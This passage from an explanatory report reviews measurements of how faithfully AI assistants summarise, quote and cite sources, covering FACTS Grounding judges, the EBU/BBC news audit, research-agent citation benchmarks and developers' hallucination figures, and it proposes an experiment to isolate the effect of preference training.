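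These scores depend heavily on the judges. Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. The accuracy, precision and recall they report for each judge imply that people accepted 252 of the answers and rejected 68.

| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught (of 68) | Faithful answers wrongly rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version of the test) | 10 | 3 |
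| GPT-4o (first version) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current version) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (current version) | 46 | 69 |

The current judges catch far more errors than the old ones, but people accepted most of the answers these judges reject. Passing every answer would have matched people's verdicts on 79% of these answers, compared with 76% and 72% for the two current judges.

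On average, the old judges passed 86% of the 320 answers and the current ones pass 70%, so replacing the judges and adjusting their instructions lowered the score by 16 points on the same answers. People passed 79% of them. If those people were right, the current scores are probably a little too low. The public results show a similar drop. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently from the first version of the test, and the model scores 69.9% on the second version, which uses the same prompts.

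The choice of judges may also affect the ranking. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own outputs. The current judges are a Gemini model and an OpenAI model, so Claude models are no longer judged by a model from their own family.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can be unfaithful without adding any names or numbers if it applies a result about one group to everyone. For example, if a paper reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 120 men over 60, the summary "the drug lowers blood pressure" is too broad.

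Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether ten models overgeneralised in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the ten models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

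We would expect that trend if raters liked bold conclusions and training had taught the models to supply them. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, so the trend doesn't show that preference training was the cause. All of these models are now more than a year old.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test of news answers, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of four assistants. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers.

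| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's results considerably raise the widely quoted 45% figure. The other three assistants averaged 34%, and 18% for sourcing problems. All four had similar accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

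"Sourcing" here covers more than citation precision. An answer could fail by citing a page that did not support a claim, giving no source, or making an unverifiable claim about its sources. The journalists knew the material well, so they were good judges of whether an assistant had misrepresented it. But they also had an interest in the result, because they were judging how technology companies used their employers' work.

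Some errors would have been easy to prevent. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included quotes that don't appear in the articles it cited. It also changed a union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. In 2022, GopherCite was constrained to quote only text that was on the page. That constraint would have blocked both the invented and the altered quotes, but not a genuine quote credited to the wrong person, which also happened.

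The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. On BBC questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), a drop too large to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quotes the 2025 results in its coverage of an EBU appeal in July 2026.

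A Polish press-research company, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, has since repeated the test with 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports almost the same totals, with a significant error in 46% of answers, accuracy problems in 19% and sourcing problems in 27%. The agreement on sourcing is misleading, though, because Gemini gave no sources and the 27% appears to be the average for the other two assistants. If answers without sources counted as failures, as they did for the EBU and BBC, the Polish figure would be about 52%.

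The error rate in the Polish study also varied by topic. It was 33% for topics from national newspapers and 67% for topics from luxury women's magazines. These figures are rough because each assistant answered only about 15 questions per type of publication, but a gap that wide could easily hide a real difference between two systems tested on different topics.

### Medical answers and research reports

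*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers, tested the second. According to the article, the study found that sources with working links did not always fully support the answer, even when the model retrieved documents first.

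Audits of research agents also mostly test whether cited pages support the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two. On DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. On DRACO, which has 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO scores reports against rubrics, so its 65% is not a share of citations and doesn't contradict DRBench's 94%. Neither audit checks separately whether the cited URLs exist.

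*ReportBench* (2025) uses a third set of tasks, which ask for surveys of academic research. It measures how many cited statements agree with their sources. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| System | Cited statements per report | Agreeing with their source | Not agreeing, per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.9% | about 19 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | about 26 |
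| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.1 | 44.9% | about 7 |

OpenAI's agent has the highest percentage, but it still produces more bad citations per report than Gemini 2.5 Flash because its reports cite so much more. Under FACTS Grounding's rule, where one unsupported claim fails the whole text, almost every report by any of these systems would fail. The same reports could score 79% when graded by statement and near 0% when graded as whole texts.

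Expert judgments of a report's accuracy can themselves be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts label claims from research reports and checked the labels against a small set with known answers. After the first round, 60.8% of the labels were right. Three further rounds, in which auditors reviewed the labels, raised this to 90.9%. An audit that relies on a single round of expert labels may therefore have more errors in its labels than the reports have in their claims.

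### The developers' own figures

For the newest models, much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. In a test described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, as reported by the news site Aigazine, an AI grader with web access found that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These rates are compatible, because if errors were independent, a response with seven or eight claims would contain at least one incorrect claim about 6% of the time (although a "major error" may not be quite the same as an incorrect claim). Both rates measure whether the model's statements are true, not whether the sources shown to the user support them.

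OpenAI changed some of its figures for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, after publishing them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, compares archived copies of the launch announcement.

| Hallucination rate | First copies | Later that day | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |

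Astra made about a third as many errors as its predecessor by the first set of figures, and about a fifth as many by the second. OpenAI told Forlini that the results of most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and set-up. That is a reasonable explanation for the difference between the two sets, but a few points is as large as Astra's entire error rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

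Other accuracy claims come without a base rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. OpenAI also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These conversations are harder than ordinary ones, and if the older model's total includes the flagged answers, some of the reduction would appear even if the new model were no better.

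OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the error rates don't represent average use, and that readers generally shouldn't compare them with scores from earlier cards. The same warning applies to measurements of summary and citation accuracy.

Anthropic's factual tests don't give the model any sources. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had no web search. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions, it answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

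Another common measure would give a much higher number for the same result. On AA-Omniscience, the research firm Artificial Analysis takes only the questions a model failed to get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. For Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, that would be 27 out of 39.9, or 68%. Using this measure, karozieminski's newsletter post *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* reports a "hallucination rate" of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is the worst leading model for citation work. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures willingness to guess from memory, and a model that guesses without sources might still cite carefully when it has them.

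How often a model guesses can also change from one version to the next. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is slightly lower.

On the FACTS tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 31% of questions correctly from memory and 73% with a search tool. The two tests use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of searching. On the search test, Gemini 3 Pro got more answers right (84%), but Claude Opus 4.5 got slightly fewer wrong (about 10%, compared with 12%) because it declined to answer more often. The judge compares each answer with a known correct one and doesn't check citations.

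### Why these gains can't be credited to preference training

Almost every comparison here is between finished products. OpenAI's models show the problem well.

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed FACTS Grounding | 69.6% | 50.0% | 76.2% |
| Responses with a major error (OpenAI's test) | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

Both measures got worse and then better, which suggests a real change in the models. The cause could have been the base model, the training examples, the raters' instructions, an automatic reward or the amount of reasoning before each answer, but the scores don't show which.

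The BBC's two rounds have a similar weakness. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o both times, yet its sourcing improved while its accuracy did not. OpenAI may have updated the model under the same name, or changed how ChatGPT searches and displays links, which would improve sourcing without any new training.

In research agents, the software around the model matters even more. Several agents may search, take notes and write in turn, and each can distort what the previous one passed on. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each unsupported sentence in a final report back to the agent that introduced the error. Fixes based on these traces raised citation recall by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7 points, without making the reports worse in other ways. Someone who saw only the reports could easily mistake a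 gain of that size for the result of better training.

To isolate preference training, someone would have to change it and hold everything else still. The experiment might run as follows.

1. Fine-tune one base model on good examples and save it. Then train one copy on raters' comparisons and another on further written examples that took the raters the same number of hours.
2. Give all three models the same prompts and the same documents, so that differences in searching can't affect the result.
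3. Run the test again, letting each model search a saved copy of the web. If the preference-trained model gains more here than it did with fixed documents, the extra gain comes from better searching.
4. Have experts who don't know which model wrote which text mark every claim and citation, and have other people rate helpfulness.

The results should include the number of supported claims as well as the percentage, because a model can raise the percentage by leaving things out. The team should also train each version more than once, since a single run may turn out unusually well or badly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in fully supported answers, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 900 answers from each version. (Using the same questions for all the models would reduce this somewhat.)

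Outsiders could run this experiment on an open model if they can train it themselves or if its developer publishes the intermediate versions. Only the developer has those versions of a commercial system, but OpenAI published the supervised model's score when it announced InstructGPT in 2022. Including that score reversed the apparent effect of preference training on invented content.
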